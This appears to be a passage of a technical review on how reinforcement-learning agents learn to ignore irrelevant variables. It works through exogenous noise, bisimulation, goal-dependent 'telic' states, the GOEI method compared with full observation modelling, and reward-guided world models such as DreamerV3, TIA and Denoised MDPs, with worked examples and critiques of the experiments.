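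The sunny and cloudy versions of $c_2$ therefore have the same best action but different values. This meets only the loosest of the five conditions, the one under which the agent at the fork went wrong. The agent can avoid this kind of mistake by learning $r_x$ and $r_y$ separately and planning with $r_x$ alone, as the model of Wang and colleagues does, or by visiting every core state under the same mixture of weather. If it had visited $c_1$ only in sunshine and $c_3$ only under cloud, it would overrate $c_1$.

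The curtain example does not quite fit the formula. The light that enters a room is closer to a product than a sum, since the weather makes a big difference when the curtain is open and very little when it is closed. The person can ignore the weather only because opening the curtain is best on any day. If an open curtain let in 10 units of light in sunshine and 3 under cloud, and opening it took an effort worth 5 units, the person should open it only on sunny days, and the weather would be relevant.

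Wang and colleagues give traffic lights as an example of something a driver cannot control but shouldn't ignore. Suppose crossing a junction earns 1 on green and −10 on red, while waiting earns 0. Crossing is then better than waiting on green and worse on red. If the light added the same amount to the reward whether the driver crossed or waited, the difference between the two actions would be the same on both colours. Their other example is the wind, which matters to a sailor for a different reason. It changes where the boat goes, so $y$ influences $x$, and the formula fails even if the reward depends only on the boat's position.

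Wang and colleagues also describe a case in which their split keeps more than it needs to, because one independent process drives both something useful and something useless. Suppose income from a wind turbine on the shore is added to the sailor's reward. No action affects this income, but it depends on the same wind as the boat. The boat and the turbine are therefore not independent, so the model has to keep the boat, the wind and the turbine together, although the boat and the wind would be enough for sailing well.

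### A display that records past reward

The lamp that lights up after every reward is harder to recognize as irrelevant than a duck, because an agent that looks for variables related to reward will find it. If the agent in the four-state task chooses its actions at random, it gets a reward on 33% of the steps that follow a lit lamp and on 56% of those that follow a dark one. From these figures alone, a lit lamp seems to be a useful sign that reward is less likely on the next step.

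The difference comes entirely from the core states. The lamp is usually lit when the agent has just entered $c_1$ or $c_3$, and random actions bring a reward 18% of the time from $c_1$ and 50% from $c_3$. The lamp is usually dark in $c_0$ and $c_2$, where random actions bring a reward 82% and 50% of the time. If the agent knows its core state, the lamp gives it no more information about the reward. After $c_1$, for example, the chance of a reward is 18% whether the lamp is lit or dark. The correlation also depends on the agent's behavior. If the agent always takes the best action, it gets a reward 76% of the time when the lamp is lit and 80% when it is dark, so most of the difference disappears even though the lamp works in the same way.

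Bisimulation correctly treats the lamp as irrelevant because it compares states one pair at a time. For each action, $c_1$ has the same expected reward and the same chance of leading to each core state whether the lamp is lit or dark, so the two versions belong in one group. The same applies to a counter that displays the total of all past rewards, although it keeps producing observations the agent has never seen. In the classification of Wang and colleagues, the lamp and the counter are both like the bird, because the agent's actions affect them but they do not affect the reward.

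A small change in the task can make such a display relevant. If every tenth reward brought a bonus, the agent would need the count to know when the next bonus was due, so the count would become part of the core state.

### A ring of six positions

An irrelevant variable may be hard to recognise because no sensor reports it separately. For example, suppose an agent moves around a ring of six positions numbered from 0 to 5, with 5 next to 0. It has two actions, one that moves it up by one and one that moves it down by one, so it must move at every step. The following analysis was worked out for this report and does not come from the literature.

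Every move, in either direction, takes the agent from an even position to an odd one or back, so its actions don't affect whether it will be at an even position at any given time. They do affect the remainder when the position is divided by 3. Moving up raises the remainder by 1, wrapping from 2 to 0, and moving down lowers it by 1, wrapping from 0 to 2. Together, the remainder and the parity identify the position.

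| Position | Remainder after division by 3 | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Even |
| 1 | 1 | Odd |
| 2 | 2 | Even |
| 3 | 0 | Odd |
| 4 | 1 | Even |
| 5 | 2 | Odd |

The transition rule splits into a part for the remainder, which depends on the action, and a part for the parity, which does not. An exogenous block MDP requires this form. Three states are therefore enough to describe everything the agent controls, and opposite positions share a state.

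If the agent now receives a reward of 1 each time it arrives at position 0, bisimulation has to distinguish all six positions. Positions 0 and 3 have the same remainder, but only arriving at 0 gives the reward. The agent can get the reward on the next step from position 1 by moving down and from position 5 by moving up. It can't do so from the other four positions, but they differ in whether they lead to 1 or 5. Position 0 leads to both, position 2 leads only to 1, position 4 leads only to 5, and position 3 leads to neither.

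An agent that sees its position can step away from 0 and straight back, which earns a reward every second step, or 0.5 per step on average. An agent that starts at a random position and sees only the remainder earns at most 0.25 per step on average, unless it gets some other clue such as the reward itself. This is because the remainder changes with every move, so it can be 0 at most half the time, and whenever it is 0, the agent is as likely to be at position 3 as at position 0.

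The agent needs to distinguish only two groups to choose the best action. It can move down from 1, 2 and 3 and up from 4, 5 and 0. The three-state description can't provide these groups because it merges 1 with 4, where the agent needs to move in opposite directions. A state that captures everything an agent controls can therefore be larger than the agent needs to choose well and still leave out information essential to that choice.

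The parity matters only because of where the reward is. If positions 0 and 3 had equal rewards, the three remainders would be enough to predict the rewards. If every even position had the same reward, the agent would earn it on every second step whatever it did, and could ignore its position.

### Different goals, different states

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, build a theory of states on this dependence on the goal. They point out that hungry people tend to see the objects around them as edible or inedible, while cold people see the same objects as better or worse sources of heat. In their theory, an *experience* is a sequence of observations and actions, and each policy produces some probability distribution over experiences. A goal $g$ is a preference between such distributions. If the agent considers each of two distributions at least as good as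 the other, they are equivalent, written $A \sim_g B$. The groups of equivalent distributions are *telic states*, from the Greek word *telos*, meaning an end or purpose:

$$S_g = \Delta(H) / {\sim_g},$$

where $\Delta(H)$ is the set of all distributions over experiences. Changing the goal changes what counts as equivalent, so the same experience can fall into different telic states.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, illustrate this with a walk to the park. For someone who only wants to get there, all the routes belong to one telic state. For someone who also wants coffee, they split into the routes that pass a favourite café and those that don't. Similarly, a person who wants to cross a street needs to know where the crossing is and what the signal shows, while a person who wants a taxi on the same street needs to know which vehicles are taxis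 and whether they are free. Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe the states first and then evaluate them. Amir and colleagues argue that for people and animals, the description and the evaluation both come from the goal.

A telic state groups whole experiences by how desirable they are, while a core state groups present situations by what can follow from them. When the goal in the four-state task is to collect as many rewards as possible, two histories with three rewards in five steps are equivalent, even if one ends in $c_0$ and the other in $c_2$, where the agent needs to take opposite actions. In the 2024 paper, Amir and colleagues accept that an agent acting on an estimate of its telic state loses information and may not behave optimally, and that telic states need not have the Markov property.

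They also used the theory to infer the goals of rats. Each rat sniffed an odour and then poked its nose into one of two wells to get sugar water, which came sooner or in larger amounts from one well than from the other. For each rat, the researchers looked for the goal that best matched its choices, by weighing large amounts against small ones, short delays against long ones, and right against left. The fitted goals gave significantly more weight to large amounts and short delays than goals fitted to simulated rats that chose at random. This is good evidence that the rats wanted more sugar sooner, but it doesn't test whether they grouped their experiences into telic states. A plot of one rat's reaction times comes closer to testing that, because the times were correlated with the rat's telic state but had no consistent relation to the number of trials it had done.

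An agent with several goals could keep every variable that matters for any of them. Walsh and colleagues propose a method that does this to carry an abstraction over to new tasks. It solves a sample of earlier tasks, finds the relevant variables in each, and keeps every variable that was relevant in at least one. This is cautious, but if the goals vary enough, the agent ignores very little.

In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn to ignore features that don't matter for a task. They asked 33 participants to learn which fruit was preferred by Pac-Man-like characters, which varied in colour, mouth direction and stripe orientation. Each feature had two possible values, giving eight kinds of character. In each block of trials, two randomly chosen features determined the preference. Participants knew that one feature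 was irrelevant, but not which one. They were told after each choice whether it was right, and they earned more money if they learned faster. A block ended after a run of 8 to 12 correct choices, or after 80 trials. The relevant pair kept changing during the session, so participants who kept using every feature that had ever been useful would soon have been using all three.

Cortese and colleagues fitted two versions of Q-learning to each participant's choices in each block. One version had eight states, one for each kind of character, while the other had four and used only the relevant features. (Two states would have been enough if choices did not affect which character came next, because all characters that prefer the same fruit would then be bisimilar. But ignoring another feature could not produce those two states, since the preference depended on a combination of features.) The four-state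 version fitted better in 212 of the 449 blocks, or 47%. For most participants, the eight-state version fitted better in the first block and the four-state version fitted better in the last.

The shift suggests that people learned to leave out the irrelevant feature, but the comparison has a weakness. The four-state version, which Cortese and colleagues call an "oracle", had the right two features from the start, while the participants had to discover them. It also learned faster in simulations, so someone who solved a block quickly for another reason, such as a run of lucky guesses, could appear to have ignored the irrelevant feature. The researchers also excluded people who failed to learn three or more blocks or completed too few, and among those people the eight-state version fitted a larger share of blocks.

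A second experiment provides better evidence that reward affects which features people use, because it changed the reward attached to a feature. In a brain scanner, 22 of the participants earned money by making a disc on a screen grow. Without their knowledge, the disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for one of the characters' features. After two sessions of training, they did 16 more blocks of the fruit task outside the scanner. The rewarded feature was relevant in half of the blocks, and the four-state version fitted better in 123 of these 176 blocks (70%). In the other half, where the rewarded feature was irrelevant, it fitted better in 90 of 176 (51%). Compared with the later blocks of the first experiment, participants ignored the irrelevant feature significantly more often when the rewarded feature was relevant, but there was no significant change when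 the rewarded feature was irrelevant.

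## Finding core states by predicting actions and rewards instead of observations

Unlike the participants in the fruit experiment, an agent that receives 64 equally dissimilar observations has no hint that anything in them is irrelevant. Takahashi and colleagues cite that experiment as a case of reward reducing the number of states people use. Their method, goal-oriented environment inference (GOEI), reduces the number of states using an agent's own experience, by grouping observations according to how well the groups predict actions and rewards. They had presented a forerunner in 2022 as "reward-oriented environment inference". They compared GOEI with complete environment inference (CEI), which also predicts every observation, as methods for partially observable problems normally do.

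### A model that predicts every observation

CEI assumes that the agent is in some internal state $s_t$ at each step, and it fits a model with three factors:

$$p(o_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\; p(r_t \mid s_t).$$

The factors are tables that give the probability of each observation in each state, of each transition, and of a reward. Multiplying them over many steps gives the probability of all the agent's observations and rewards, and learning means finding states and tables that make this probability high.

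The agent knows neither the states nor the tables, but either would be easy to estimate from the other. CEI therefore alternates between them, using a standard technique called *variational Bayes*. It first holds the tables fixed and works out $q(s_t)$, the probability of each state at each recent step. Then it holds those probabilities fixed and updates the tables by counting. For the observation table, the count for observation $o$ in state $s$ becomes

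$$\Theta_{os} = \Phi_{os} + \sum_t q(s_t = s)\, \mathbb{1}(o_t = o),$$

where $\Phi_{os}$ is the count from before and $\mathbb{1}(o_t = o)$ equals 1 if the agent observed $o$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. If the agent is 70% sure that it was in $s$ when it observed $o$, the count rises by 0.7. The transition and reward tables work in the same way. The result is only an approximation to the exact Bayesian answer, because the technique treats the states and the tables as independent of each other.

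The factor $p(o_t \mid s_t)$ is what lets noise in, because the fit improves with every persistent noise bit that the states store.

### Observations as conditions

GOEI replaces the three factors with two:

$$p(r_t, a_{t-1} \mid s_t, s_{t-1})\; p(s_t \mid o_t).$$

The first factor gives the probability of the latest action and reward, given the groups before and after the action. The second is a soft version of the abstraction $\phi$ and gives the probability that an observation belongs to each group. Observations appear only as conditions, to the right of a bar, so making them predictable does not improve the model's fit.

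The usual transition rule specifies the distribution of $s_t$ from the previous state and action, so it doesn't fit in one Bayesian model with $p(s_t \mid o_t)$, which specifies the distribution of $s_t$ from the current observation. Takahashi and colleagues therefore reversed the transition rule, so that the model infers the action from the states before and after it. They accept that this "may look unnatural", since the action comes before the state it leads to. But the factor only describes which action probably caused a given move between states, and the agent doesn't use it to choose actions.

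The four-state task shows how this assigns an unfamiliar observation to a core state. Suppose the agent has been acting at random, and its tables already match the illustrative probabilities given earlier. It was in $c_3$, took $a_0$, received a reward, and now has an observation that starts out equally likely to belong to $c_2$ or $c_3$. A move from $c_3$ to $c_3$ results from $a_0$ 90% of the time, and entering $c_3$ brings a reward 90% of the time, so the score for $c_3$ is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The score for $c_2$ is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. The probability that the observation belongs to $c_3$ is therefore $0.81/0.82$, or about 99%. Without the reward, both scores would have been 0.09, and the agent would have needed another visit to tell the two states apart. The calculation does not use the noise bits in the observation.

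Like CEI, GOEI alternates between inferring states and updating tables. One table counts how often each observation fell into each group, and the other counts actions and rewards for each pair of successive groups. Neither table is enough for planning, because the Bellman equation requires $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and $p(r \mid s)$. GOEI estimates these two distributions separately, by counting transitions and rewards between the groups it has already inferred. These estimates don't affect how it groups observations.

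### Adding states and following changes in the rules

GOEI doesn't require the number of core states to be set in advance. Its prior over groups is a *Dirichlet process*, which allows any number of groups but makes it likely that most observations fall into a few of them. The process divides probability among the groups like pieces broken off a stick. The first group takes a random fraction of the stick, the second takes a random fraction of what remains, and so on without end. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how quickly the pieces shrink. At $\alpha = 1$, the first three groups get a half, a quarter and an eighth of the stick on average. The agent can start with a few groups and add a new one when an observation doesn't fit well into any existing group.

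Both methods also use a Dirichlet process for the rules. Each step belongs to one rule table in a list that can keep growing. If the environment changes, the agent can start a new table, and if the old rules return, it can reuse the old table instead of learning them again.

Learning proceeds in batches of $T$ steps. After each batch, the updated tables become the starting point for the next, and the agent no longer revises its view of earlier steps. This saves memory, but early mistakes remain in the counts. For example, the agent may have put an observation into the wrong group before it knew what the groups were. GOEI corrects such mistakes by forgetting. Each time it encounters observation $o$, it shrinks that observation's count for group $s$ before adding the new evidence:

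$$\Theta_{so} \leftarrow (1 - \eta_t)\,\Theta_{so} + q(s_t = s), \qquad \eta_t = (1-\rho)\,(1 - q(s_t = s)).$$

If the agent is certain that the observation belongs to $s$, then $\eta_t = 0$ and it forgets nothing. If it is certain that the observation belongs to another state, it multiplies the old count by $\rho$. In the experiment $\rho$ was 0.95, so fourteen visits that contradict an old assignment cut the count for that assignment by about half.

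### Choosing actions by sampling

The agent has to explore while its model is poor and stop exploring when the model is good. Takahashi and colleagues use an extension of *Thompson sampling*, a method for problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown rewards. Their agent draws one set of transition and reward rules at random, in proportion to how probable it considers each set. It solves the optimal Bellman equation for that set and takes the action with the highest average value across the states it might be in. When the agent knows little, different draws lead to different actions. As it becomes more certain, the draws become more alike and its behaviour becomes more consistent.

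The decision in $c_2$ gives an idea of the speed. With the illustrative probabilities, the direct route back to $c_3$ is worth taking only if it succeeds more than about half the time, and it actually succeeds 10% of the time. Suppose the agent knows everything else about the task and at first considers every success rate equally likely. After $n$ failures in a row, it assigns probability $0.5^{\,n+1}$ to a success rate above one half. A random draw will favour the direct route with the same probability, which is one in eight after two failures and one in 64 after five.

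CEI and GOEI used the same sampling method, so differences in their performance come from how they infer states, not from how they explore.

### The experiment

Takahashi and colleagues tested both methods on the task with four core states, four noise bits and 64 observations. They tried three kinds of noise. In the first, each bit flipped with probability 0.1 at every step. In the second, the probability was 0.1 after one action and 0.9 after the other. In the third, it was 0.1 or 0.9 depending on the reward. The discount factor was 0.95, and the agent updated its tables every 500 steps. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

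The rules also changed during each run. In one version of the environment, the reward probabilities switched every 5,000 steps, so that core states with a 0.9 chance of reward had a 0.1 chance and vice versa. In another version, the transition probabilities switched instead. Either switch reversed the best action in all four core states, so an agent that had learned the best actions and did not adapt would nearly always choose the wrong one.

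GOEI's share of optimal actions approached 100% within the first 5,000 steps. It recovered after changes to the rewards and after changes to the transitions, with all three kinds of noise. CEI followed the changes in reward but not the changes in transitions, and it ended up using 64 states.

Takahashi and colleagues measured the quality of the states with two conditional entropies. Entropy measures uncertainty, here in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms (a fair coin toss has 0.69 nats). The *information loss* $H(c \mid s)$ is the uncertainty about the true core state that remains once the agent's internal state is known, and it should be zero. The *information reduction* $H(o \mid s)$ is the remaining uncertainty about the observation, and it should be as high as possible without information loss. GOEI reached $H(c \mid s) = 0$ and $H(o \mid s) = 2.7$.

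The value of 2.7 for $H(o \mid s)$ is close to the highest an agent can reach without losing information about the core state. An agent that knows the core state exactly and nothing else is uncertain only about which of the 16 noise patterns is present. If they are equally likely, its uncertainty is $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$. Takahashi and colleagues give a theoretical upper bound of 4.15, roughly $\ln 64$, but an agent can reach it only by merging all 64 observations into one state, which discards the core state. The table gives both measures for several ways of grouping the observations, assuming that all 64 are equally likely.

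| Internal states | Information loss $H(c \mid s)$ | Information reduction $H(o \mid s)$ |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 observations separate | 0 | 0 |
| Core state and one noise bit (8 states) | 0 | 2.08 |
| Core state only (4 states) | 0 | 2.77 |
| Core states merged in pairs (2 states) | 0.69 | 3.47 |
| Everything merged (1 state) | 1.39 | 4.16 |

GOEI's 2.7 is therefore close to the best possible result. If the entropies came from windows of 500 steps, the small sample alone would lower the figure by about 0.06, which would account for most of the 0.07 gap.

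The number of states also affects how quickly an agent can tell a change in the rules from bad luck. Takahashi and colleagues point out that 500 steps give GOEI an average of $500/4 = 125$ data points per state, but give CEI only $500/64 \approx 7.8$. This probably explains why CEI adapted to changes in reward but not to changes in transitions. After a change in reward, it has to re-estimate only one probability for each state, and eight visits are enough to tell 0.9 from 0.1. When transitions change, it has to re-estimate which of 64 states each action leads to, from about four visits per state-action pair.

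GOEI's advantage is smaller before it has found the groups. It still has to assign each of the 64 observations to a group, and each one appears only about eight times per update. The visits also become uneven once the agent behaves well and spends most of its time in $c_3$. With the illustrative probabilities, each observation from any other core state then appears fewer than three times in 500 steps.

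The comparison with CEI has a weakness. Takahashi and colleagues state that CEI cannot use a Dirichlet process for its states, so they set its number of states to the number of observations. CEI's 64 states are therefore partly a result of this design choice. They cite an earlier model, the infinite POMDP, which predicts observations without fixing the number of hidden states in advance. A comparison with such a model would have been fairer. Its states would probably also have come to represent noise eventually, but it might have started with few states and learned faster than CEI.

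### Noise that responds to actions

GOEI predicts actions instead of observations, but in a redundantly observable problem the noise may depend on actions, so predicting them might let noise back into the learned states. The following test of this is an original calculation, not a result from Takahashi and colleagues.

Suppose the agent acts at random in $c_3$. With the illustrative probabilities, $a_0$ keeps it there 90% of the time and $a_1$ moves it to $c_2$ 90% of the time, so the next core state reveals the action with 90% accuracy. The remaining uncertainty about the action is

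$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.325 \text{ nats}.$$

Now suppose the internal states also store one noise bit that flips with probability 0.1 after $a_0$ and 0.9 after $a_1$. Whether the bit has flipped is a second, separate clue to the action that is also right 90% of the time. The two clues agree in 82% of cases, and the action is then about 99% certain. In the other 18% they cancel out, leaving the two actions equally likely. On average, the uncertainty falls to 0.179 nats. Averaged over all four core states, weighted by how often a randomly acting agent visits them, it falls from about 0.15 to 0.08 nats.

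GOEI can therefore predict actions better by storing the bit, even though the bit has no effect on reward. The other two kinds of noise don't cause this problem. A bit that changes by itself gives no information about the action. A bit that responds to reward gives information about the previous reward, but the model predicts the current one, and the bit doesn't improve that prediction once the core state is known.

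In the experiment, GOEI still found the core states when the noise depended on the action. One likely reason is that the agent soon stopped acting at random. If each core state determines the action, the previous core state is enough to predict the action perfectly, and the noise bit adds no information. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make a related point about *inverse models*, which infer an action from the states before and after it. If the agent follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each abstract state, the inverse model's prediction depends only on the earlier state. They therefore expect inverse models to be most useful early in training, when the agent's choices are varied or changing fast. GOEI is also most likely to include noise in its states during this period. A harder test would have the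 agent explore at random throughout, or learn from recordings of random behaviour.

A different problem arises once the policy has settled, because predicting actions then amounts to copying the policy. The four-state task happens to suit GOEI because no two of its core states share both a best action and a reward probability, so action and reward are enough to tell all four apart. In a task where two core states had the same best action and reward probability but led to different states, a settled agent could merge them without predicting any worse. This might do no harm until the rules changed and the two states needed different actions.

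### Groups that predict perfectly but plan badly

Even without noise, GOEI's objective can favour the wrong groups. One example, again an original calculation, is the ring of six positions with a reward for arriving at position 0. The positions can be divided into the four groups $\{0\}$, $\{3\}$, $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,5\}$.

Moving up always takes the agent from $\{0\}$ or $\{3\}$ to $\{1,4\}$, then to $\{2,5\}$, and then to $\{0\}$ or $\{3\}$. Moving down takes it through the same groups in the opposite order, so any two successive groups determine the action. The agent receives the reward exactly when it enters $\{0\}$. The four groups therefore predict every action and reward with certainty, and keeping all six positions separate could not improve the predictions. No other set of four or fewer groups can predict both perfectly. A prior weighted towards fewer groups will therefore favour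 this set over the six separate positions.

But the agent needs to move in opposite directions from 1 and 4, and likewise from 2 and 5.

The consequences depend on how the agent plans. Suppose it first explores at random and then computes a policy from its counts. In these counts, moving down from $\{1,4\}$ leads to $\{0\}$ half the time and to $\{3\}$ the other half, and moving up from $\{2,5\}$ does the same. Both moves appear worthwhile, so the policy always chooses them. An agent that starts at 0, 1 or 5 then earns 0.5 per step, the best possible rate. An agent that starts at 2, 3 or 4 moves back and forth between 3 and its neighbours and never earns anything.

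GOEI's agent keeps updating its counts, so it would probably lower its estimate after enough failures and get out. A better policy for the same groups is to move up from 0 and down from everywhere else. This policy reaches the reward from every position and then earns 0.5 per step, but it takes a longer route than necessary from 4 and 5. From a random starting position, it needs 2.83 steps on average to reach its first reward, compared with 1.83 for an agent that can tell all six positions apart. If each agent returned to a random position after every reward, this policy would earn 0.35 per step and the other agent would earn 0.55.

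GOEI fails here because it has to infer the action from the move but never has to predict the move from the action. Every move in the real ring is deterministic, but with the merged groups, moving down from $\{1,4\}$ appears to have two equally likely outcomes. The separate transition counts show this, but GOEI doesn't use them to revise its groups.

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues had already proved a similar result for inverse models in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021). They constructed a small deterministic problem in which two states with equal rewards require different actions. If the two are merged, every action can still be identified from the states before and after it, so an inverse model can merge them without losing accuracy. Requiring the states to predict the immediate reward does not help, because the two rewards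 are equal. An agent that planned with the merged state earned half the best possible return. Since the merged description predicts actions and rewards perfectly, the example applies to GOEI too. Efroni and colleagues give another deterministic problem in which a one-step inverse model merges states that the agent needs to keep apart.

Rakelly and colleagues also trained agents on a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They first trained an inverse model on 50,000 steps of random play, then had agents learn the game using only the model's representation of the screen. The player controls the paddle but not the fruit, and the representation did not record the fruit's position accurately. The agents learned more slowly and reached a lower score than agents whose representation predicted its own next state. The researchers did not run this experiment with reward prediction added.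 In principle, adding it would force the representation to include the fruit at the moment of the catch, when the reward arrives, but not earlier, when the player still has time to move.

### Possible repairs

Rakelly and colleagues proved that a representation is sufficient for any reward if it retains as much information as possible about its own future, given the agent's actions. Such a representation must keep everything that is predictable, including persistent noise. They conjecture that no representation with less information would be sufficient for every possible reward. CEI's 64 states would therefore be useful if the reward suddenly depended on one of the noise bits. CEI would already have states that distinguish the bit's values, while GOEI would have to split its groups and learn again. The experiment doesn't test this, because both kinds of rule change altered the rewards or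 transitions of the four core states but left the same four as the core.

Allen and colleagues looked for a way to learn Markov states without predicting observations or using reward. They too found that an inverse model isn't enough. In their example, merging two of four states leaves every action identifiable, but the probability of the next move then depends on what the agent did earlier. So they added a second task, in which a classifier judges whether pairs of states really came one after the other or were shuffled. In a simulated grid of 36 positions, agents that received only noisy images and used the resulting states learned as fast as agents that knew their exact position. States from the inverse model alone did about equally well there.

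Their theory assumes a block MDP, in which irrelevant detail at one step does not depend on the irrelevant detail at earlier steps. In the task used by Takahashi and colleagues, the noise persists between steps, so it would help the classifier tell real successive observations from shuffled ones. When each of the four noise bits flips with probability 0.1, at most one bit differs between real successive observations in 95% of cases, compared with 31% for shuffled observations. A classifier that uses these bits can therefore identify many of the shuffled pairs, and training it would encourage the states to store the noise.

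A more direct fix would make GOEI also predict its next group from the current group and the action. In the ring, this would favour separating 1 from 4, because moving down from them leads to different groups. It would also discourage storing noise, since a bit that flips at random makes the next internal state harder to predict. But the easiest next state to predict is one that never changes, and Allen and colleagues warn that a representation trained only to predict itself can collapse into a single state. Predicting actions and rewards would help prevent this, but a designer would have to balance the two aims. With too much weight on predictable transitions, the agent might merge real core states whose transitions are random. Nobody appears to have tested this version of GOEI.

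### What the experiment leaves out

The results are limited to a small task with clean noise, where a method that predicts actions and rewards found the right four states and adapted to new rules faster than one that also predicts observations. The figures here come from the 2023 preprint. Takahashi and colleagues published the work in 2024 with the same abstract, so its main claims did not change.

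All the tests use the same arrangement of four core states, with two actions and rewards of 0 or 1. Takahashi and colleagues compared GOEI only with CEI. They didn't include ordinary Q-learning on the 64 observations, which would have shown how much the grouping helps, or a method that looks for bisimilar states. They chose the batch length and forgetting rate to make the search for useful states as efficient as possible, and report only one pair of settings. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would not have that advantage. They call GOEI highly explainable because its model contains only core states, but they didn't test whether people could use the model to understand or predict what the agent does.

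GOEI's greatest practical limitation is that it assigns observations to groups using a table with a separate entry for each observation. The agent learns an entry only by meeting that observation repeatedly. A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly every entry in its table would have a count of one. GOEI would need a way to recognise that a new image resembles earlier ones in the respects that matter. The lists of 64 numbers used as observations in the experiment were deliberately designed to rule out such resemblances.

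## Using reward to filter distractions out of images

Agents with cameras use an *encoder* instead of a table like GOEI's. The encoder is a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers called the *latent state*. Many of these agents also learn a *world model*, which predicts how the latent state will change after each action, and they practise on its predictions as well as in the environment. The way the encoder is trained determines what the latent state keeps. Most commonly, it is trained to redraw the image from the latent state, which fills the state with background detail.

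### Why redrawing an image stores its background

DreamerV3, a world model on which much current work builds, learns by minimising a sum of errors. Apart from a term that predicts when an episode ends, the sum is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term is the error in redrawing the image, and the second is the error in predicting the reward. The third, a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how much the latent state inferred from a new image differs from the one the model predicted before the image arrived. It therefore penalizes storing anything unpredictable.

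A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, while the reward is one number. The image error is a sum over pixels, so if a robot fills 5% of the image, improving every background pixel reduces the error 19 times as much as improving every robot pixel by the same amount. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) call this "reconstruction bias" in *STARWM*.

Storing fresh coin tosses gave CEI no benefit, but storing background that changes at random can lower DreamerV3's loss, because the loss multiplies the divergence by a weight $\beta$. Suppose one patch of the image is black or white with equal probability at every step, and the image error and divergence are both in nats. Storing the patch's colour reduces the image error by 0.69 and raises the divergence by 0.69. At $\beta = 1$ the two changes cancel. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value Zhang and colleagues use in their own extension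 of DreamerV3, the weighted divergence rises by only 0.35, so storing the colour lowers the total loss.

The researchers measured the effect in a simple environment called NoisyShape, where the agent's actions change the colour, size and type of a shape that covers between 1% and 21% of the image. Rewards are random numbers, so they don't indicate what matters. After training, the researchers fitted small networks, called probes, to predict the shape's properties from the latent state. After DreamerV3 had predicted 15 steps ahead without seeing new images, a probe identified the shape's type every time if the shape stayed in a fixed position on a plain background. Accuracy fell to 68% when the shape jumped to a random position at each step, and to 29% when random video frames were also placed behind it. Guessing would give 25%. In another version with 20 possible backgrounds, a probe identified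 the background from DreamerV3's latent state 82% of the time.

### Making distances match rewards

Three methods from 2021 and 2022 used reward to keep the background out, and later researchers have built on them or used them as baselines. The first, *deep bisimulation for control*, comes from *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2021). It doesn't redraw images at all. Bisimulation requires exact matches, which are rare among camera images, so this method replaces its groups with distances. For two images with latent states $z_i$ and $z_j$, the encoder minimises

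$$\Bigl(\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W(\hat{P}_i, \hat{P}_j)\Bigr)^2.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward, $\hat{P}_i$ is the predicted distribution of the next latent state, and $W$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the rewards differ by 0.6 and the next states are 2 apart, with $\gamma = 0.95$ the latent states should be $0.6 + 0.95 \times 2 = 2.5$ apart. Two images that differ only in the video behind the robot have the same reward and lead to the same next latent states, so their distance should be zero.

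The method did well on simulated robots with natural videos behind them, and on a highway driving task it learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day. But Wang and colleagues point out that true bisimulation distances are hard to compute. In practice, agents learn a version that compares states only under their current policy, so they may need information that the distance leaves out. Suppose $a_0$ earns 1 and $a_1$ earns 0 in one state, the rewards are swapped in another, and the task ends after one action. An agent that acts at random expects 0.5 in both states, so the distance between them under its policy is zero, even though the best action is different in each.

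### Two branches in competition

*Task Informed Abstractions*, or TIA, which Fu, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021), goes back to redrawing images but divides the work. It trains two world models side by side, one for the relevant part of the image and one for the rest. Each draws a picture, and a learned mask decides, pixel by pixel, how to combine the two. Without the divergence terms, the two losses have the form

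$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{relevant}} = E_{\text{image}} + E_{\text{reward}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{irrelevant}} = E_{\text{image}} + \lambda E_{\text{alone}} - \mu E'_{\text{reward}}.$$

$E_{\text{image}}$ is the error of the combined image. $E'_{\text{reward}}$ is the error of a predictor that estimates the reward from the irrelevant branch. Because of the minus sign, the branch learns to increase this error while the predictor learns to reduce it, which removes reward-related information from the branch. $E_{\text{alone}}$ is the error when the irrelevant branch reconstructs the whole image by itself. Without this term, the relevant branch could reconstruct everything while the irrelevant branch stayed blank.

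Fu and colleagues reported large gains over earlier methods on control tasks with natural distractions. Their approach assumes that signal and noise come from independent processes and occupy separate pixels. This holds for a robot in front of a moving crowd, but Wang and colleagues note that it fails when the camera shakes, because the shaking moves the robot and the crowd together.

### A price on the useful part

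A Denoised MDP divides the latent state into three parts. The agent controls $x$, while $y$ changes by itself. The third part, $z$, may depend on everything, but it does not affect $x$, $y$ or the reward. The agent learns its policy from $x$ alone.

This structure does not settle what goes where. Wang and colleagues observe that a model could put the entire image into $x$ and still fit the data. They therefore look for the fit in which $x$ carries the least information about the observations, and train with

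$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\,\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-}x} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-}y} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-}z}\bigr), \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ covers the errors in images and rewards. A lower $\beta$ makes storage in $y$ and $z$ cheaper than in $x$.

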